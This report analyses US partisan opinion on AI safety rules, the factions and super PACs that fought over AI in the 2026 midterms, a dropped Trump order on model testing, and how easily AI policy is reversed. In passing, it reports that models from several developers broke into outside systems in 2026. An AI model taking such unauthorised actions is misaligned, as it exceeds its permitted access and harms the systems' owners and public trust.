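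Voters divide more by party over AI's effect on jobs. Early in 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50 per cent of employed Democrats, but only 32 per cent of employed Republicans, worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about who will gain and lose from AI already tended to follow party preferences (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. A politician who wanted to make AI a partisan issue could probably do so more easily over jobs than over loss of control.

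### Support for safety rules

Most voters in both parties support nearly every AI safety rule that pollsters have asked them about. The table combines questions from Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026). It also includes the April 2025 survey by Eichen and colleagues and the June 2026 question on government review.

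| Proposal | Date and sample | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety measures, with approval from a government board before release | January 2025, 1,228 people | 74% | 74% | Transformer |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |
| No building of AI until it is controllable | Same | 83% | 84% | Tech.co |
| A guaranteed off switch | Same | 83% | 88% | Tech.co |
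| Rules that put the public interest ahead of innovation | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | 77% | 83% | Fox News |
| Strict government regulation | April 2025, nationally representative | 54% | 66% | Eichen and colleagues |
| Formal government review before wide release | June 2026 | 64% | 76% | Star-Telegram |
| A law authorising the AI Safety Institute | January 2025, 1,228 people | 48% | 63% | Transformer |
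| More government regulation, instead of self-regulation by companies | October 2026, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | 61% | 82% | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

The gap between the parties tends to be small when the question describes a safeguard and larger when it asks about the government's role. The government board in Transformer's poll is an exception, and it can be compared with the AI Safety Institute because the same people answered questions about both. Republicans liked the board much better, even though it could have stopped a company from releasing a model and the institute never had that power. The likeliest reason is that Biden's administration had founded the institute, though many respondents in both parties were unsure about it and may never have heard of it. The question about the board also offered an unpopular alternative, which was no regulation of developers at all.

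The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution in deploying AI, ran Transformer's poll. None of these questions mentions what a rule would cost, and some are hard to disagree with. More than 80 per cent of each party wants an off switch, which leaves little room for a partisan gap.

Eichen and colleagues found that party made no significant difference to support for strict regulation once they controlled for ideology, age, income and other characteristics. The parties could still disagree, because ideology is a large part of what separates Republicans from Democrats, and controlling for it removes much of the party gap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides better evidence that the general idea of regulation isn't ideological. It reports a survey in seven countries in which political ideology did not predict whether people agreed that "AI requires regulation". However, that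 estimate combines all the countries and could hide a divide in one of them.

Voters do divide by party over whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries. In Fox News' May 2026 poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. But after the University of Maryland gave people arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats supported it. Republicans may dislike international cooperation in principle but still accept a particular agreement once they have heard the case for it.

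### Trust in the government and in companies

Pew's repeated questions show most clearly how opinion has changed. The latest figures come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In all its figures, Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

| Pew's question | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
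|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| | June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | February 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | February 2026 | 53% | 65% |

On every question Republicans became more relaxed and Democrats more wary. The biggest change was in confidence in the government, where Republicans overtook Democrats after Trump succeeded Biden. This had happened by March 2025, two months into Trump's term, when Pew asked a separate sample of 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans did, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. More Democrats (54 per cent) trusted the European Union to do so.

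Some of this is reasonable. A Democrat who wanted companies to report their test results had just seen Trump end that requirement, and a Republican who thinks good regulation means light regulation had reason to be more confident. But most people follow AI policy much less closely than they follow the president. In January 2026, 57 per cent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had confidence in the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of all registered voters, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Loyalty to Trump probably explains much of that difference.

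Few likely voters in either party trust AI companies with safety. In a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters, 18 per cent of Republicans and 8 per cent of Democrats trusted them to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. The companies' general reputations have become more partisan. In the Axios Harris ranking of well-known brands, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). The scores for Nvidia, Meta and X also shifted in Republicans' favor. The newspaper's statement that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies goes too far, because the gap between the parties doesn't measure how low either side's opinion is.

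The partisan gap for Anthropic was only one point. Trump had attacked the company as left-wing in February, so Republican voters should have turned against it if they copied his opinions of companies. They may not have known enough about it to have an opinion. In Pew's survey that month, 6 per cent of adults used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and 44 per cent used ChatGPT.

### How much do voters care?

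Voters can agree on a rule but care about it to very different degrees. In NBC News' exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for reasons largely unrelated to safety, such as their effect on electricity, water or the neighbourhood. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans. A Republican legislator who votes against a popular safety rule may therefore lose fewer votes than polls on that rule suggest.

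Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In April 2026, 51 per cent of voters said the Democrats would handle it better and 46 per cent said the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error, according to Fox News (2026). In an NBC News poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, a third of voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI policy, and another 24 per cent saw little difference between the parties and so had no party line to follow yet.

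### Politicians are further apart

At first, local and state politicians did not divide much by party either. In surveys of local US officials, support for regulating AI rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023, as ChatGPT became famous. Among Republican officials, it rose from 43 to 68 per cent. The parties differed more over policy than over what they expected AI to do.

Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and found broad support for regulating AI in both parties, even for stricter regulation. Only about 2 per cent of those they contacted replied, so legislators with an interest in AI may be overrepresented. They also followed bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, and concluded that whether AI becomes partisan depends on how politicians define the problem, what tools they propose, who takes part,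 and which existing policy field the bill enters. A bill on AI in policing, for instance, becomes part of an existing dispute about crime and race. Earlier research had found local officials of both parties comfortable with using AI to plan for natural disasters, a subject on which the parties disagreed less.

By 2026 members of Congress had divided by party over AI. The news outlet NOTUS classified 256 of them as positive, critical or mixed on AI, based on their public statements and the bills they had sponsored. It rated nearly 70 per cent of Republicans as generally positive and nearly 60 per cent of Democrats as generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of either party took the other side's position. Two years earlier, twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats on a House task force had agreed on 85 recommendations about AI.

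These categories are rough. NOTUS counted support for faster building permits as positive and support for safeguards as critical, although a legislator could want both. It also asked every member to check the result, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed", many after worried calls from their staff. Still, several Republican legislators told NOTUS they preferred roughly that the government leave AI alone, and no poll has found that most Republican voters want this.

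Republican politicians haven't always followed the party line on AI either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill, after 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban.

### How party cues change opinions

Most voters don't have time to study audits of frontier models. They can instead adopt the views of politicians they trust, or oppose whatever the other side proposes. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on immigration attitudes, traces this idea to the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that the public relies on politicians and the media to form its views on policy. Later research suggests that these cues work best when an issue is complex and people know little about it, as is the case with AI safety policy.

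Cohen's welfare experiment showed how strong party cues can be, but climate policy is a closer comparison to AI safety because it also asks people to make sacrifices now to avoid harm that experts predict. In *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) used national surveys from 2014 and 2016 and found that most Republicans believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats. In an experiment that presented climate policies as coming from either Democrats or Republicans, each side preferred its own party's proposal. This held both for cap-and-trade, usually a Democratic idea, and for a carbon tax that returned its revenue to the public, which conservatives had promoted. People also overestimated how partisan everyone else was, and this affected their own support. The broad majorities worried about AI could likewise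 split by party over a particular bill, even though they agree about the danger.

Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, compared news coverage with polling over time to see how the partisan divide over climate change developed. They found that messages from Democratic politicians tended to come before increases in Republican scepticism. Their explanation is that many Republicans heard Democrats championing the cause and reacted against it. The order of events fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since something else could have driven both. If they are right, a party can damage an AI safety policy's chances by promoting it too visibly as its own.

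### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attaches party names to AI safety rules. The closest experiment concerns AI itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some first read a short message saying the chatbot was biased against their party, and ChatGPT changed their minds 28 per cent less than it did for people who read a neutral message. Those who read the bias warning also argued back more and were less receptive. People can evidently distrust an AI system for partisan reasons, but the experiment didn't cover regulation.

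A poll by Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, came close to testing the effect of party names. When the question named nobody, 57 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans opposed a bill to stop states from regulating AI. The pollsters then told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill, and 70 per cent wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. Trump's name may have caused the increase, but so may the change in the question, which now asked what leaders should do. We can't separate the two effects without a comparison group that didn't see his name. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* took the opposite approach and showed voters well-known people's statements about AI with the names removed.

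A proper test would be inexpensive. Ma and Miles randomly varied the parties' positions on a trade agreement. *Politics of Food* (2025), a registered trial on using antibiotics to treat diseased citrus crops, has separate Trump, Biden and control groups. Researchers could do the same with a rule requiring an outside audit of each frontier model before release. A third of participants would read that Trump and congressional Republicans had proposed the rule, a third would read that Democratic leaders had, and a third would see no sponsor.

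Each group would need about 350 people to give a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 70 to 60 per cent within one party. With three groups in each of two parties, that makes about 2,100 participants. Half of each group could read a much weaker version of the audit, to show whether the rule's content matters to people. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

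### Could party leaders still divide voters?

Trump has not turned most Republican voters against AI regulation so far. He praised the companies' "self-policing" on 29 September 2026. Between 7 and 15 October, 61 per cent of Republican likely voters in Georgia said the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. The question was nearly a direct choice between Trump's position and his critics'. Some of these voters may not have heard of the Accord, and without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell whether their support had already fallen.

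Even so, I would not call the agreement secure, because most people have never had to choose between an AI safety rule and their party. They may have to soon. Two days after the midterms, according to MeriTalk, one House Democrat had already called for a pause on advanced AI development as the party's first priority in the new Congress, and another had endorsed the idea. If Democrats become the main public voice for AI safety, Republican voters could turn against it, as Merkley and Stecula think they did on climate. Republican sponsors such as Hawley make that less likely. Trump could also win over Republicans by backing a testing law, although some Democrats might then lose interest in it.

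Voters have divided by party over whom to trust with AI, but not over basic safety rules, though party leaders could still divide them on those. Support for mandatory testing before release, which stood at 72 per cent in each party in 2026, is a good measure to watch. If Republican support drops after Democrats introduce a testing bill, and nothing new has emerged about the risk, the most likely explanation will be that Democrats sponsored the bill.

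## Which factions compete over AI, and should safety advocates take sides?

The politicians and donors who fight over AI policy don't split neatly by party, though party leaders could still divide voters over AI safety. In May 2026, Trump's allies in the technology industry talked him out of signing an order on model testing that many of his other supporters wanted. In that year's midterm campaigns, the main industry network spent millions of dollars supporting Democrats, and a rival network that Anthropic helps to fund supported both Republicans and Democrats.

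### Who the factions are

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people competing over AI policy into six groups. One group, AI ethics campaigners, has influence but spends nothing on elections. The table describes the other five.

| Faction | What it wants | Leaders and funders | Where it finds allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investors and executives | One light federal law in place of state laws | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, David Sacks | The White House; moderates who want data-centre jobs |
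| Populist Republicans | Government testing, and protection for children and workers | Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley; no super PAC of their own | Left-wing populists on data centres; safety groups on testing |
| AI safety groups | Binding rules for the most powerful models | Public First, Anthropic and some of its staff | Legislators in both parties |
| Left-wing populists | Less power for AI companies | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar, teachers' unions, some technology workers | Safety groups on state laws; populist Republicans on data centres |
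| Moderates in both parties | Federal rules that leave room for growth | Lori Trahan, Jay Obernolte, Josh Gottheimer | Whichever side needs their votes |

The investors believe that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects incumbents and helps China. Their network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 as a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million between them. The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and has one arm for Democrats (Think Big) and another for Republicans (American Mission).

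Former representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose it. Public First also has a separate arm for each party. Anthropic has given $40 million to the group's nonprofit. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for lobbying frees other donors' money for campaigns.

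The two networks' dispute over regulation is also a business rivalry. Molly White, who researches technology money in politics, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that it "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". But the companies are divided internally. OpenAI itself favoured the testing order that Trump dropped in May, and some of its employees gave money to the safety side.

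Left-wing populists care most about who controls AI, and they disagree about the technology itself. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) reported that some progressives want a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control. Unions are pressing for strict rules but also hope their members will build the data centres, according to *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (Axios, 2026).

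Moderates have little money of their own, so the other factions compete for them. When House Democrats set up a commission on AI, advocacy groups complained in a letter that its leaders had deep ties to Big Tech (Axios, *Inside Democrats' AI division*, 2026). Think Big endorsed one co-chair, Josh Gottheimer, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $1.6 million on another, Valerie Foushee.

### Alliances across party lines

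Opposition to data centres produces the widest alliance. In November 2026, voters in ten states went against the industry on 40 of 41 local data centre measures, according to Gage. In South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024, the Democrat Annie Andrews called the Republican senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her.

Child safety unites some of the same people. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) compared Democrats' campaign against harmful chatbots with the campaign against tobacco companies in the 1990s. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump needed to hear from "the pro-family and child-safety movement", religious Americans and workers.

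These alliances are better at blocking proposals than at writing laws. A union worried about jobs and a church group worried about AI companions can both oppose a ban on state AI laws. Neither needs to care whether a developer tests its models for deception, so safety groups can't count on them for support when Congress negotiates over frontier models.

### The order Trump did not sign

On 21 May 2026, Trump indefinitely postponed signing an order on AI testing while technology executives were travelling to the White House to watch him sign it. The order would have let developers voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Officials had negotiated the wording for weeks, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unusual skill at hacking. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic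 and OpenAI both supported the plan.

Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. He then called Trump to object. He feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licence and that a later president could make it compulsory. Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, also called.

Many of Trump's supporters wanted stricter rules than the order contained. That week more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, had signed an open letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, 79 per cent favoured government testing and 87 per cent favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, but other pollsters have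 also found that most Republicans favour testing.

Trump said the order could get in the way of America's lead over China, which is a real argument about the order's drawbacks. Access explains who won better than loyalty does, because both sides were loyal to him, but Bannon's side wrote a letter while Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg could get him on the phone. Musk and Zuckerberg also had a commercial reason to avoid delays, which raises the question of industry capture. But two of their biggest competitors wanted the order, so one faction of the president's coalition, together with part of the industry, defeated another.

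The victory was partial. Twelve days later Trump signed the June order, with a maximum review of 30 days instead of 90.

Meanwhile, officials made decisions about individual models without published rules. The White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but didn't apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which British government testers found almost as capable. The loyalty test requires comparisons like this one, but officials may still have had an honest reason to treat Mythos more strictly, since it came first and Anthropic itself had warned of the danger.

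### How much the networks spent

Both networks have announced larger sums than their Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings show. In April 2026 Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its lead committee's FEC filing for 2025 lists $50.3 million in receipts, and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, White's tally based on FEC data, puts the whole network's super PACs at $80.8 million. Some of the gap may be pledges, or gifts to an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

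The next table compares press-reported totals with spending on federal candidates in FEC filings. The press totals and two of the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. The count for Public First comes from Citation Needed's *Public First*.

| Group | Total in press reports | FEC-based count | Result |
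|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | $27.9 million (Gage) or $37.3 million (Citation Needed) | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races undecided |
| Public First | $63 million, its own figure | $23.3 million | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Tomorrow Together | $6.5 million | No separate count | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | More than $1 million against each of two candidates | No separate count | All five targets lost |

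The FEC-based counts cover only spending for or against federal candidates. They leave out spending on staff, on general advertising about AI, and on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. The committees' reports on the last weeks of the campaign were due on 3 December, so the counts may rise.

By Gage's count, safety and populist super PACs, which wanted stricter rules, spent $44.4 million on candidates, while the industry network spent $27.9 million. Citation Needed's higher figure for Leading the Future would narrow that gap but not close it.

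Neither side has been open about its finances. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $20.7 million in receipts for Public First's Democratic arm by the end of September. About $15 million of that came from the network's nonprofit, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. On the other side, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission hid their spending by each paying nearly all of it to a newly formed company.

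### What the money bought

Leading the Future's 41 wins are less impressive than they look, because most came in safe seats. It entered three competitive general-election races and lost all three, including Graham's. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) described a "back the winners" strategy, in which super PACs give modest sums to near-certain winners to gain goodwill and improve their own win records. It also found that crypto and AI money had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. That finding mostly reflects spending by crypto, which put $64 million into Ohio's Senate race alone.

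A network that wants to block laws doesn't need to win close races if it can make legislators grateful or nervous. But its support has not reliably won politicians over. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received over $1 million in support from Leading the Future, called for "federal guardrails" after winning, and Donalds supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had written New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was far from the front-runner, and Weigel thought the attention helped Bores. He lost in June, after the network had spent about $8 million against him and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $15 million supporting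 him.

Everyone in that primary was a Democrat, so the national swing against Republicans can't explain the result. The two networks' budgets can't explain it either, since Bores had nearly twice as much outside money on his side. Attack ads may have worked better than supportive ones, or voters may have preferred another candidate.

The win hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Greg Brockman dropped plans to give a further $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

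### Why the landslide hides the effect

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* pointed out. The Democrats Public First supported won, and most of the Republicans it supported lost, as we would expect that year even if its advertising had no effect.

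The same problem affects the populists' perfect record. Gage counts eleven defeated targets, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people were Republicans. The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million to defeat. A swing towards Democrats can't explain his loss, but one race is too little evidence to conclude that the ads worked.

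A better measure would compare the targeted Republicans with similar Republicans whom nobody targeted. If the first group lost eight points since the last election and the second lost six, the campaigns might explain the two-point difference. Even that estimate could be too high, because campaign groups prefer to target candidates who already look weak.

### Should safety advocates back both parties?

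Public First supports candidates in both parties so that neither comes to oppose safety. The best argument for this is that safety bills will probably need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56 seats, so they need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, which means about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, cited the 60-vote requirement after the election. His network benefits when regulation looks difficult, but he is right about the number. Climate policy suggests a longer-term reason to work with both parties, since Republican voters seem to have grown more sceptical after Democrats championed the cause.

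Critics can reply that the strategy has achieved little. Public First supported at least four Republicans who lost, and any Republican who wins also helps to elect a Republican Speaker, who may never allow a vote on a safety bill. A Republican can also accept the help and still follow Trump. These are good reasons to choose Republican candidates carefully, but one terrible year for the party doesn't show that the money would be wasted in a normal year.

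Left-wing populists want Democrats to claim AI as their issue. Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington* urged the party to "own this issue" and stand up to industry lobbying. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, told the Associated Press that AI had been a "jump ball" until Trump gave Democrats the lead. A party that wins votes by promising AI rules has a strong reason to deliver them, and voters know whom to blame if it doesn't. If the party wins a majority, it also decides which bills get a hearing.

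But a party can claim AI safety as its issue without having a policy on it. Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans can't control, and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Claiming the issue for Democrats could also give Republicans a reason to repeal whatever passes.

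Guardrails Alliance has a related aim, to make AI money "politically toxic". If candidates lose votes by accepting the industry's help, the industry can no longer frighten legislators with its budget. This doesn't require taking a party's side, as the campaign against Gomez showed. But the aim is awkward for Public First, because voters who learn to distrust AI money may distrust Anthropic's too. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive group, said he would rather none of these super PACs existed, but while they do, he wants some of the money to support regulation.

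While Trump is president, a federal safety law will need Republican votes or his signature, so safety advocates have reason to work with both parties. They can still take sides against a donor, a bill or an individual legislator, but tying the cause to one party is a bigger risk.

### The advertisements against Trahan

In *The Flood*, Leicht offers a third view. He thinks the safety movement has become too hostile to compromise. In 2026 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have set federal safety rules and preempted many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, responded with ads against Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight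 vigil for dead children.

Leicht admits that he likes the draft and doubts that it would have passed anyway. He thinks the greater damage is that the next legislator who cares about safety and is willing to bargain now knows that proposing a new idea may bring an attack ad. He expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies go public, and he wants them to fund a wider range of safety groups, including some that would accept such a deal.

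Leicht also gives the safety groups' side. They expected to get better terms by waiting, because public concern was growing and states kept passing laws. They had also formed a broad alliance to defend state laws, and the unions and child-safety campaigners in it would never trade those laws for rules on frontier models.

The decision to wait looks better since the election. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act that summer, and in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) now calls requirements like those in the bill "table stakes". Her updated version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, make developers report near misses and let the government pause a model when its developer fails to control a catastrophic risk. The landslide and the summer's break-ins probably did more to bring this about than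 any advertisement. The groups have won better proposals, but no federal law has passed yet.

That bet on waiting doesn't justify the ads' content, because a group can oppose preemption and still tell voters what a bill would do for safety. The group does well on the sponsor test, however, since it attacked a Democrat over a provision it had also fought when Republicans proposed it.

### Testing the Democrats' own claims

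Democrats have begun to claim credit for AI safety, and the four tests apply to them as well. Trahan wrote that it was "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won". Many did, but seven of Public First's 17 candidates lost, including Bores, and many Democrats would have won in the landslide whatever they said about AI. She also called the argument about losing to China "debunked", because California still has leading AI companies after passing its law. But that law has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to tell.

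Exaggerated claims of credit do little harm if the policy is sound. Trahan acknowledged that the FRONTIER Act has a Republican co-author and that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws. She also described CAISI as the government's main AI testing office, although its new name includes Trump's slogan. The turnover test will apply once Democrats control Congress in January. It would be a good sign if they kept the centre's work going.

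A policy isn't captured just because a party hopes it will win votes, either. Maddie Kriger of Tomorrow Together said that getting AI right would be "critical to winning people's votes", but a party may seek votes by doing what it believes in. A candidate's past conduct helps show whether the belief is sincere. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, both newly elected to the House, had written state AI laws before the midterms made the subject so popular. There is less evidence of sincerity for candidates who first took up AI safety in October.

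The sponsor test will be harder. Trahan's bill would let the government pause models while Trump is still president, and his administration has already tried to drive agencies and contractors away from Anthropic. Democrats who support that power only under a Democratic president would fail the test unless they could give a reason other than party. Fear of abuse is a fair reason, but they could address it by requiring officials to publish their findings and letting companies appeal to a court, and then vote for the power whoever is president.

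The loyalty test is whether a party investigates its allies as readily as its opponents. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would "need to plant new forests". Models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic all broke into outside systems in 2026. OpenAI's president gave mostly to Republicans, while a network that Anthropic helps to fund spent most of its money on Democrats. If Democratic committees question OpenAI and Meta about the break-ins but spare Anthropic, they will be favoring a political ally.

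## Why are AI safety policies so easily reversed?

American AI safety policy has so far consisted mostly of company promises and presidential orders, and a new president can revoke an order in a day. Biden's AI order lasted 448 days, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked it along with many others. Many of the Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 promised AI rules, and how long any new rules last will depend partly on their legal form.

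If Congress had written the order's reporting duty into a statute, it would probably still be in force. Republicans controlled both houses in 2025, but they had only 53 senators, and most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a final vote. They would have needed seven Democrats to vote with them to repeal the duty.

### What it takes to undo a policy

The table ranks five instruments, starting with the easiest to undo.

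| Instrument | Who can undo it | What that takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The company that made it | Nothing formal | The Accord on Super Intelligence |
| Executive order | The president | A signature | Biden's AI order |
| Agency rule | The agency, usually on the president's instructions | Public notice, comments, and reasons that a court can review | The health nondiscrimination rule that covers AI |
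| Budget line | Congress, or a president who vetoes the spending bill | A new spending law, or no renewal when the money runs out | Pay for staff at CAISI |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Majorities in both houses, usually with 60 Senate votes, and a signature or a two-thirds override | The Take It Down Act |

A budget line can protect a programme better than a rule does, because a president can't lawfully spend the money on something else while it lasts. But Congress has to renew most funding every year, and a programme can end because one house leaves it out.

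In September 2024 Biden's Commerce Department tried to give the reporting duty a firmer basis by proposing a rule that would have required the companies to report regularly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump's officials could have repealed a finished rule only by going through the same process, and courts can block a reversal that officials justify poorly. In 2020, for example, the Supreme Court stopped Trump from ending a programme that protected people from deportation if they had immigrated as children, because his officials had not adequately explained the decision.

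A rule finished in late 2024 would have been vulnerable to repeal, because the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majorities, with no filibuster, if the president agrees. A government that wants its rules to survive has to finish them well before an election.

Congress has passed one narrow AI law. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The House passed it 409 to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, and Trump signed it in May 2025. Victims of this abuse could already describe what had happened to them, whereas the worst harms from frontier models are still predictions.

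A policy that is easy to undo may still last if nobody gains by undoing it. The promises AI companies made in 2023 had less legal force than Biden's executive order on AI but lasted longer, probably because Trump had never campaigned against them.

### How often do later governments undo policies?

*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) studied nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that 74 per cent had never been revoked. An order had an 11 per cent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signing president's party had controlled Congress. Biden signed his AI order while Republicans held the House, which should have made it slightly less likely to be revoked.

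Party doesn't explain most revocations of executive orders. The orders a president revokes usually came from a president of the same party, and in 29 per cent of cases the president who revoked an order had also signed it. Much of this is routine removal of outdated orders. In 1986, for example, Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, and his White House called them all obsolete or inactive.

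The study builds on Thrower (2017). *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* used survival analysis, a method for studying how long things last, to test whether politics affects how long an order survives, and found that it does. But when Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in the data and reran the analysis, many of the political effects changed size or direction depending on which other factors they controlled for. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most consistent. A change of party probably does make an order more likely to be revoked, but the 4.5-point figure is a rough estimate.

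Presidents can also weaken an order without revoking it. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change earlier orders, they had revoked 31 per cent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21 per cent.

Long-run averages may also understate the risk of reversal today. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked 9 of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump cancelled at least 59 of Biden's actions.

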